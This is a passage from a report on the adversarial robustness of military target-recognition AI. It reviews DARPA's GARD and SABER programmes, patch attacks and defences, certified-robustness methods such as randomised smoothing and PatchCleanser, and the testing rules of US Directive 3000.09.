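The defence figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that a new defence recovers. The defence improvement over baseline defence (DIBD) divides this recovery by that of an established defence. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 percent, and adversarial training, the established defence, brings it back to 38 percent and the new defence to 66 percent, the DFOM is 56/80 = 0.7 and the DIBD is 56/28 = 2. These values were the image targets for the second of GARD's three phases. The final target was a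 DFOM above 0.95, which in this example means more than 86 percent accuracy under attack.

DARPA excluded military systems and datasets from GARD, so the programme's results apply only indirectly to target recognition. DARPA also told teams to rely on published attacks instead of inventing new ones. That rule complicates adaptive testing, because an adaptive attack has to fit the defence it targets, though researchers can often adapt a published method.

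### Public tools and the APRICOT photographs

GARD's most visible product is a set of free tools, which DARPA announced in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built them. Armory is a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that predates GARD. Google contributed "test dummies", deliberately flawed defences that researchers can use to practise finding faults. Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared the approach to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them.

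The fourth item, APRICOT, is a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed adversarial patches. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (*APRICOT*, 2019) designed the patches at MITRE to make detectors report objects that were not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers then photographed the patches in public places with their phones. The table shows how often a patch made the detector it was designed against report the intended false object.

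| Detector | Patch pasted into image files | Patch photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% |

The patches usually took up less of the photographs than of the image files, so printing, light and angle do not explain the whole drop. Detectors that the patches were not designed for reported the intended object in the photographs between 0 and 14 percent of the time.

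The patches made the detectors report some false object much more often, in 15 to 43 percent of photographs depending on the pairing of patch and detector. But the labels depended partly on a patch's shape. The detectors often called round patches kites or umbrellas, and square ones televisions, handbags, books or kites. A plain bright card of the same shape might therefore have caused some of these errors, and the volunteers did not photograph any as a control.

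APRICOT gives researchers real photographs for testing, which few could afford to collect. It contains no military vehicles or aerial photographs, and its patches are meant to make detectors report objects that aren't there, not to hide real ones.

### Adversarial training and patch removal

Adversarial training was the standard defence when GARD began. DARPA's call for proposals noted that it was slow and protected only against the kind of change used in training. The tests on radar images described earlier found the same limit.

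A second family of defences detects the patch itself. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector on everyday photographs with patches pasted in and tested it on APRICOT. It found 98 percent of the printed patches, with an average precision of 94 percent. A version trained on patches of random noise scored almost the same, so the detectors had probably learned to spot any bright, highly textured card. Their most confident false alarms were mostly colourful objects. Patches would be much rarer in military footage than in APRICOT, where every photograph contains one, so a larger share of warnings would be false.

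*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough GARD-funded test of this idea. Its defence adds a step before an existing object detector, which needs no retraining. A small network first marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second procedure fills in the marked area to a complete shape, in case the network missed part of the patch, and blacks it out. The detector then processes the rest of the image.

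Liu and colleagues compared the defence with adversarial training and three kinds of image filter. They used 1,000 overhead images from the public xView dataset and pasted one patch at a random position in each. They tested one attack that ignored the defence and one adapted to it. The scores are mAP for the middle of three patch sizes.

| Defence | No patch | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
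|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Image compression | 23.3% | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| Smoothing the whole image | 21.8% | 14.2% | 7.9% |
| Smoothing suspicious areas | 19.1% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 27.2% | 23.6% | 23.0% |

Image compression seems to recover about half of the lost score, but very little once the attacker takes it into account. Its DFOM falls from 0.53, above GARD's first target of 0.3, to 0.12. Its DIBD under the adaptive attack is 1.6, which would still meet the first target of 1.3, but only because adversarial training, with which it is compared, recovered so little. Segment and Complete has a DFOM of 0.79 under the adaptive attack, between the second and third targets. These figures are calculated from the published scores, and GARD's own evaluations used other scenarios.

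Adversarial training did badly here, but the comparison may be unfair. Training on the overhead images took about 1,200 hours of GPU time, compared with about 43 for the patch-finding network, so the team could make only ten passes through the data.

The results for Segment and Complete also need some caution. Liu and colleagues designed the adaptive attack themselves and describe it as the strongest they found, so a more determined opponent might do better. They also placed patches at random, so a patch often covered background. If a patch were on a vehicle's roof, the defence would black out part of the vehicle, and the detector would have to recognise the rest.

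They also tested the defence on 138 APRICOT photographs containing printed patches. The number in which the detector reported the patch's intended object fell from 11 (7.97 percent) to 3 (2.17 percent). MITRE had printed those patches two years before the defence existed, so this part of the test was not adaptive.

### Consistency over time and between views

A third family of defences checks whether detections are consistent across images. A lorry should not become a building in the next frame, and a system should detect the same objects from two cameras pointed at the same place. Intel and Georgia Tech led a GARD team that worked on what I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) calls "coherence techniques".

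Checks over time can miss a patch that hides a vehicle in every frame, because the frames agree. Checks between views are harder to fool because the patch has to work from both directions at once. Suppose a patch hides a car from 80 percent of directions and two drones watch from unrelated positions. In 32 percent of cases only one drone reports the car, and the disagreement can raise an alarm. In 64 percent of cases both drones miss the car, so the check can't help.

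In the FlyTrap tests on drone trackers, an adaptive attack made one such check almost useless and weakened another.

### Why many published defences failed

Earlier research had found drops like the one between the last two columns of the xView table. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that they could bypass ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples. The next year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all claimed to be secure against white-box attacks. Seven made it harder for standard attack software to find damaging alterations but did not eliminate them. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

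Developers then began to include adaptive attacks in their tests, but in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and co-workers broke thirteen more defences, most of whose developers had tried such attacks. The developers' attacks had been too weak or had left out part of the defence. Developers want their defences to work and tend to stop attacking them too early, which is also a reason for caution about Segment and Complete.

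In 2019 Carlini and co-workers published guidelines for such tests, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Under these guidelines, developers should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, attack the complete system, including the defence, and release their code so that others can try to break it. They should also check the attack itself. For example, accuracy should fall to zero when there is no limit on how much the attacker may alter an image. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and a high score under a smaller limit is not evidence that the defence works.

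Public leaderboards such as RobustBench now run the same strong attacks on every model, which makes scores comparable. In 2017, the best model of Mądry and colleagues scored 46 percent under attack on a set of small colour photographs. In 2024, Bartoldson and co-workers reached about 74 percent on the same set, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. They estimated that larger models would level off at around 90 percent. People also reach only about 90 percent on such images, because some alterations change what the picture shows.

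Progress has been steady, but the scores come from tiny images with slight changes, so they do not carry over to a patch, a net or a coat of paint. A stronger attack could also lower the scores, and only a mathematical certificate can rule that out.

### SABER's tests of military systems

GARD tested models, mostly with public images, while SABER tests complete machines outdoors. The reason, according to DARPA's *SABER*, is that researchers have usually tried their attacks in far more controlled settings than a battlefield, so the risk to military systems in operation remains largely unknown. The programme is building a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy, that can attack such systems with physical objects, altered data, cyber attacks and electronic warfare.

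Bastian (2025), the programme manager, describes two nine-month exercises in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to possible contractors. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain while the red team tries to lower its average speed. In the second, a rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control while the red team tries to make the missions fail. Neither exercise scores target recognition directly, but both measure how perception errors affect the vehicle or drone, which mAP cannot measure.

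According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan has four stages: four months of preparation, the two exercises, and a short final stage for writing up the lessons. SABER covers only models that classify or detect. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it excludes large language models but accepts attacks on the computer that runs the model, provided that they affect the AI.

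Bastian's presentation defines the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

In this formula, *P* is the share of its normal performance that the machine keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. Each exercise has four experiments, and the goal is for *R* to be 40 percent higher in the last than in the first.

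If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres per hour normally and 16 under attack, *P* is 0.8. If *T* and *C* are also 0.8, *R* is 1.25, short of the goal of 1.75. If *P* has half of the weight, the red team could reach the goal by cutting *T* and *C* to 0.34 each, without slowing the vehicle further. An army would want to know about cheaper attacks, but it could not tell from *R* alone whether the vehicle had become less reliable. DARPA would have to publish *P* separately to show that.

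Three contractors are known. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract under which it and Scientific Systems Company will develop physical attacks and evaluation tools.

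The first two contracts date from 1 February 2026. If the 24 months began then, the ground-vehicle exercise should run until early 2027 and the drone exercise until late that year. Neither DARPA nor the contractors appear to have published any exercise results by December 2026. Bastian's plan marks part of the programme as classified, so the most useful findings may stay secret.

### Protecting the system instead of the model

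Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An opponent can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the software that delivers images to the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that tests of generative AI concentrate on flaws in single models and neglect the wider system of users and software.

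Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs. A tampered model file or compromised software library can change the output without such an input.

They assume that the attacker already has access to the computers. An opponent who paints a lorry needs no such access, so better network security would not stop the paint from working. The system-level measures that could help against paint or a decoy are those RAND recommends, such as a second kind of sensor and a continuous record of each object.

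The economic argument against robust models comes from Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Let *A* be an ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and *z* the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that none fools the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

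$$z < A\,p.$$

If a model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its inputs are attacked, a robust replacement can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy without doing worse overall. Many robust models lose more than that and cost far more to train, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies to keep the accurate model and reduce the risk by other means.

They accept that the answer changes when errors under attack are more harmful. If such an error is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points and still be the better choice. Missing a missile launcher could easily justify that ratio.

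Their assumption that a robust model resists every attack is generous, however. Suppose instead that it gains *g* points of accuracy on attacked images and loses *z* on the others. With equal costs, it pays off when

$$p > \frac{z}{z+g}.$$

In the radar experiment by Peng and colleagues, adversarial training against pixel attacks lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points and raised it on attacked images by 44.6, so it improves overall accuracy if more than 3.5 percent of images are under that attack. On the overhead images in *Segment and Complete*, adversarial training lowered the clean score by 5.0 points and raised the score under attack by 1.5, so more than 77 percent of images would have to be attacked. The second figure is rough because mAP is not a share of correct answers, but the gap is large enough to matter. Whether a robust model is worth using depends heavily on the attack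 and the sensor.

In war, *p* also depends on the opponent. An army that fields the more accurate but undefended model because attacks are rare gives its opponent a reason to attack more often.

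## Mathematical certificates for classifiers and detectors

Tests like GARD's show only that a defence has survived the attacks tried so far, whereas certified robustness is a proof that a model's output will withstand every alteration within a stated limit. For classifiers of ordinary photographs, such proofs now cover either a faint change to the whole picture or any change inside one small patch. Proofs for object detectors are much weaker. The alterations that Russian forces have made to their vehicles and aircraft fall outside these limits.

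### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier a provable guarantee by adding noise to the image many times and taking a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, on a scale where pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the answers.
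3. Report the most common answer, or no answer if the vote is too close.
4. From the counts, estimate the probability of the most common class, *p*<sub>A</sub>, and of the runner-up, *p*<sub>B</sub>, and calculate how far an opponent would have to move the image to change the result.

Lecuyer and co-workers had proposed a version of this method, with a looser guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible formula for the last step. The answer cannot change if the alteration is shorter than the certified radius

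$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the original image, in a space with one dimension for each pixel. Suppose that a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the cloud lies in the region that the classifier labels "tank". If an opponent alters the image by a distance *d*, the whole cloud moves by *d*. The "tank" region could have any shape, so the proof assumes the worst one, which has a flat boundary directly across the cloud's path. That boundary lies Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>)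 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, and the move brings the centre *d*/*σ* standard deviations closer to it. The share of "tank" answers therefore stays at or above

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can grow to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + *d*/*σ*). "Tank" keeps its lead as long as

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{d}{\sigma},$$

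and solving for *d* gives *R*. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a longer distance from these two probabilities alone.

Take *σ* = 0.25, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1. Then

$$R = 0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.32.$$

An alteration of this length could change one pixel by 0.32, or every pixel of a 128 by 128 image by 0.0025. Now suppose that someone repaints part of a vehicle, and a 20 by 20 pixel area of the image changes by 0.5 per pixel. The length of that alteration is

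$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.5^2} = 10,$$

about thirty times the certified radius. The classifier may still give the right answer, but the proof no longer applies.

Stronger noise increases the radius but also obscures the vehicle. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least about 0.99993, which limits *R* to about 3.8*σ*. For the radius to cover the repainted area, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.6, more than two and a half times the difference between black and white.

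### What smoothing costs in accuracy and time

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a public set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
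| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds on one graphics card. A vote among 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds, still only about seven images a second. This vote produced no answer for 12 percent of the images. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent may be able to make the system abstain often, even within the certified radius.

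The classifier also has to recognise objects in noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images, and later researchers put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the best results now come from diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain. On the standard set of small colour photographs, its certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 76.1 percent, against 29.2 percent for the best earlier method it tested, and certification was nearly ten times as fast. The radius here is the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels, so it isn't comparable with the radii in the table. The method is faster because it replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image and calculates the effect of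 the noise on that approximation. The paper calls the certificates statistically sound, but real networks are not linear, and a gain of 47 points deserves an independent check before anyone relies on it.

All smoothing certificates have a small chance of being wrong, usually up to 0.1 percent, because they are based on a sample of noisy copies. *LipNeXt* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use them where security is critical. The objection seems minor for target recognition, since the smoothed ImageNet classifiers gave a wrong answer or no answer for at least a third of unaltered images.

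Designers can avoid sampling by building the guarantee into the network. They limit every layer so that no class score can change by more than the length of the alteration. If "tank" leads by a margin *m*, an alteration shorter than *m*/2 lowers its score by less than *m*/2 and raises any rival's by less than *m*/2, so "tank" stays ahead. The certificate requires only one run of the network. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) reports that such methods can be ten times as fast as smoothing, but that they work with fewer network designs and often certify shorter distances. *LipNeXt* scales the approach to networks with a billion parameters.

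### Masking out a patch

A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it easily exceeds any certified distance. Patch certificates instead allow any change to the pixels within a limited area. The best-known method is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in 2022. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, which overlap so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is.

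The software first classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it reports that answer. If the answer under some mask differs from the majority, the software keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others in turn. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, the software reports it. If no minority answer does, the software reports the majority answer.

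To certify a test image, evaluators check that the classifier is right under every mask and every pair of masks. If it is, and an opponent then adds a patch, one of the masks will cover the patch completely. The answer under that mask is correct and stays correct under any second mask. The software rejects any wrong dissenting answer, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct answer. The software therefore reports the correct class whatever the patch looks like, whether that class started in the majority or the minority.

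The proof depends on three conditions. The defender must know the patch's maximum size, because the masks have to be larger than the patch. There must be only one patch, unless the defender uses many more masks. The classifier must also still recognise the object with two masks over the image, which is often the hardest condition to meet. The table gives results for patches covering 2 percent of the image, or 2.4 percent for the traffic signs. The first two rows come from a comparison in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from tests in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

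| Images | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Ten easy ImageNet classes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Traffic signs, training with masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The result depends heavily on the objects, as the traffic signs show. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits, and Saxena and colleagues could not certify one of the networks they tested on any of the 651 speed-limit images. They then trained the networks on images with pairs of masks added, which raised certified accuracy from 4.8 to 60.0 percent for the better network and from 1.7 to 53.5 percent for the other. When they added actual patches to the images, the better network classified 85.7 percent correctly with the defence. The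 attack targeted the undefended network, so an adaptive attack could push accuracy lower, but not below 60.0 percent on those images.

Military vehicles can also differ in small details, as a T-72 does from a T-90, so the figure for ten easy classes is probably a poor guide to target recognition. Training with masks might also lead a network to classify radar images by their background, because it learns to use whatever remains visible when the centre is blank. In MSTAR this includes grass that helps to identify the vehicle's class, so the network could be certified on many images because it recognises the ground.

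Lyu and colleagues report that their method reaches a higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, 75.5 percent, with one round of masking instead of two. They prove that the masks cover every possible patch often enough, but not that the vote among the masked images then gives the right class, so PatchCleanser's 62.1 percent is the safer figure.

### Images that already contain a patch

Evaluators certify clean test images, but the user of a fielded system doesn't know whether an image is clean. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved that the usual masking check never certifies an image whose patch has fooled the classifier. The classifier is wrong on the whole image but right when a mask covers the patch, so the two answers disagree and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still recover the correct label, but the user has no proof that the label is correct.

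*MRCert* combines up to four masks at a time to work out whether an image has no patch, one patch or more than one. It can then certify some patched images. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy on patched images was 35.1 percent with a patch 16 pixels wide. The proof assumes that every incoming image is clean except for at most one patch of limited size, so it doesn't cover an image with a net over the vehicle.

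Certified detection provides a weaker guarantee, that the system will warn the user whenever a patch has changed its answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extended this guarantee to images that earlier methods could not certify, such as those the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. Someone has to deal with each warning, however, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that these systems frequently fall back on another procedure. For a target recogniser, the fallback would usually be an analyst, whose time is already scarce.

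According to *PatchCensor* (2021), a certified detector may mistakenly certify an attacked image instead of raising a warning. This can happen when the classifier already gives a wrong answer on the parts of the image that the patch does not touch, and the patch makes the remaining answers match it. The paper suggests using the detector's results on clean images to estimate how often this could happen.

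### Weaker guarantees for object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector produces any number of boxes, each with a position, class and score, and then deletes boxes that overlap too much. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) explain in *LipSSD* that these steps make guarantees hard to obtain, and they describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. Their detector limits how much its class scores can change but leaves the box positions unrestricted, and it comes with no certificate. In tests against attacks not used in its training, an adversarially trained version scored up to 15 mAP points higher than a standard detector with the same training.

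*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the few certified results. The software draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image, blanks out the area on each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. If a line does not cross the adversarial patch, one of its two blank areas covers the patch completely. The software removes duplicate boxes and adds the rest to the detector's normal output. Certified recall is the share of real objects that no patch within the stated limit can hide. The table gives certified recall for a patch covering 1 percent of the image, on two public sets of everyday photographs.

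| | VOC, 20 classes | COCO, 80 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision without the defence | 94.3% | 70.3% |
| Average precision with it | 92.9% | 69.3% |
| Certified recall, patch far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Certified recall, patch close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Certified recall, patch on the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly, but its guarantee is weakest where the threat to vehicles is greatest. The Adelaide roof patterns, for example, correspond to the last row. Even there, the certificate counts an object as found if a box of the right class overlaps any part of it. The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects. It does not cover patches that make the detector report false objects, and adding boxes to the output does not remove those false detections.

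The size limit is harder to apply to aerial images because the objects in them are small. A square patch covering one percent of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image measures 100 by 100 pixels. At 5 centimetres per pixel, a car 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long measures 40 by 90 pixels, so the patch could cover all of it. A useful certificate would have to assume a much smaller patch. Xiang and colleagues designed the defence to run without knowing a patch's size, but they stress that nobody can certify it against an attack of unknown or unlimited power.

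The 120 partly blank images also take time to process. Xiang and colleagues estimate that the system could handle 25 images a second with eight graphics cards and further optimisation. That is fast enough for video, but it needs far more computing power than a small drone carries.

*VerifIoU* (2024) applied verification to an experimental detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. The detector's boxes were unstable under a tiny change in brightness when the aircraft was still far from the runway. This finding was useful, but the network was a toy model, and a military detector would have to cope with much larger changes at long range.

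### Smoothing over synthesised radar views

Random noise suits radar poorly because noisy copies no longer look like radar images. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise with changes of viewing angle. A generative network takes a radar image and its recorded angles and produces images of the same vehicle from other, randomly chosen angles. The classifier labels each of these images, and the majority label becomes the prediction. Because the generator has learned what radar images look like, Brignac and colleagues expect that it will not carry an opponent's alterations consistently from one view to the next.

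They tested the method on MSTAR images against pixel attacks and attacks that use simulated reflecting points, including the attack by Peng and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended classifier, of a vote among 100 copies with mild noise, and of a vote among ten synthesised views.

| Test images | No defence | Mild noise | Synthesised views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
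| Strongest pixel attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| One reflecting point (Peng and colleagues) | 53.9% | 60.3% | 91.6% |
| Three reflecting points (a similar attack) | 30.5% | 27.6% | 85.6% |

The gain is measured, but Brignac and colleagues derive no certified radius to prove it, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues does not apply. That formula's proof depends on the fact that, in ordinary smoothing, altering the image by a distance *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by exactly *d*. Here the attacked image first passes through the generator, and nobody knows how far a small alteration can shift the drawn views. Brignac and colleagues leave that question to future work, along with adaptive attacks, which have broken many defences that looked equally strong.

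The comparison with noise is also weaker than it looks. Brignac and colleagues do not mention training the classifier on noisy images, and with somewhat stronger noise its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 28.9 percent, as one would expect without such training. The mild noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, so even 100,000 noisy copies of an image could certify a radius of at most about 0.008. The strongest pixel attack could change each of the 16,384 pixels by 0.005, a distance of 0.64, or about eighty times that radius. The attack's success against mild noise therefore gives little information about how well properly trained smoothing would work on radar.

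The test was small. Brignac and colleagues describe 500 images, though most of their percentages are consistent with 550. They do not say whether the generator was trained on these test images. A generator trained on ten vehicles might redraw an unfamiliar vehicle as one of the ten, which would make the method worse in the field than the classifier alone.

### What no certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that assigns every image to the same class would earn a certificate for all of them and be wrong about most. Evaluators in a laboratory know the true labels and count only correct answers, but a user in the field sees only an answer and a radius. An image that an opponent has already altered can also earn a radius, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that a radius does not show whether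 anyone has tampered with the image. They treat only a missing certificate as reliable information.

They warn that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security if users take the word "guarantee" at face value and neglect other safeguards. They also recommend restricting access to certificates, which can help an attacker narrow the search for a successful alteration. They accept, with reservations, that partial protection is better than none. They object to how people may use certificates and do not dispute the mathematics. For a developer choosing between two classifiers, certified accuracy is still a better guide than accuracy under one particular attack, because no later attack within the limit can lower it.

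Distribution shift also limits certified accuracy, which can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images. A network that recognises 22.8 percent of vehicles in new places, as Shaya's did, can have a certified accuracy of at most 22.8 percent there. A certified accuracy from one test set therefore doesn't carry over to another landscape, season or radar, and anyone approving a weapon would need certificates for images from the places where it will operate.

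Many ordinary changes also fall outside the stated limits. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual distances are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image. Either can change thousands of pixels while the vehicle stays the same, and a moving drone constantly causes both. Paint or a net covering a whole lorry exceeds the limit on patch size, and masks large enough to cover it would also hide the lorry.

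A decoy can fool a classifier without any alteration of the image. If a classifier labels an inflatable launcher a launcher, the smoothing procedure can validly certify that wrong label with a large radius, because an image of a good replica still looks like a launcher after small changes.

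## Official approval and the rule on opponents who adapt

A robustness certificate covers one model and one kind of alteration, but an official who approves a weapon has to judge how the whole system will work in the field while an opponent tries to defeat it. The main US rule for such decisions, Directive 3000.09, requires the armed forces to test weapons with autonomous functions against opponents who adapt. The directive sets no pass mark, and published tests of learned recognisers fall well short of its requirements.

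### The 2023 text and its overdue update

The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department apparently had not published a new version by early December.

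The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, although it also calls for rigorous testing. It does not mention the rule on adaptive opponents, so the rule's future is uncertain. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing.

### Which systems need senior approval

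The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and rank possible targets, as long as the operator chooses which to attack.

| System | Must pass the directive's tests? | Who approves it? |
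|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and attacks targets itself | Yes | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding |
| Weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected | Yes | The ordinary purchasing process |
| Supervised weapon defending a base or vehicle against incoming attacks | Yes | The ordinary purchasing process |
| Unarmed drone, or software that is not part of a weapon | No | The directive does not apply |

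The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition for the one before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the department for keeping the waiver and for leaving key terms ambiguous. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a section on notification of waivers that Congress has since passed in the defence act for that year.

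Most target recognisers in use today probably don't need senior review. Image-analysis software such as Maven seems to belong in the last row of the table, even when its output leads to a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

A weapon's category also depends on how people intend to use it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets on their own. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous. But an operator who approves the software's suggestions one after another, as an officer using Maven described, adds little protection against its errors. The human approval that exempts these systems from senior review may therefore be a weak safeguard in practice.

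### What the testing rule demands

A weapon of any category must go through tests that give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In 2012, the Department of Defense wrote that testing would "ensure" this, and it did not limit the countermeasures to realistic and practicable ones. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, because no test can ensure how a system will perform against countermeasures that an opponent has not yet devised.

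The phrase "realistic and practicable" plainly covers paint, nets and decoys, but it probably excludes an attacker who edits pixels inside the weapon's computer. The directive's definition of failure lists decoys, jamming and other enemy countermeasures among the causes.

The directive requires developers to reduce the risk of failure to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. It defines this risk in terms of unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. An attack on a school bus after a false alarm clearly counts, and an attack on a decoy arguably does too. If paint makes the software miss a lorry, that is not an unintended engagement, so testers would have to count such misses under the broader requirement that the system work as expected.

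For AI, the directive also asks testers to confirm that the system is "robust according to design requirements", so the result depends on who writes those requirements. A recogniser whose specification covers only green lorries could pass and still miss striped ones. The White House memorandum defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. If the updated directive adopts that definition, striped lorries will belong in the test.

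### How much evidence would be enough

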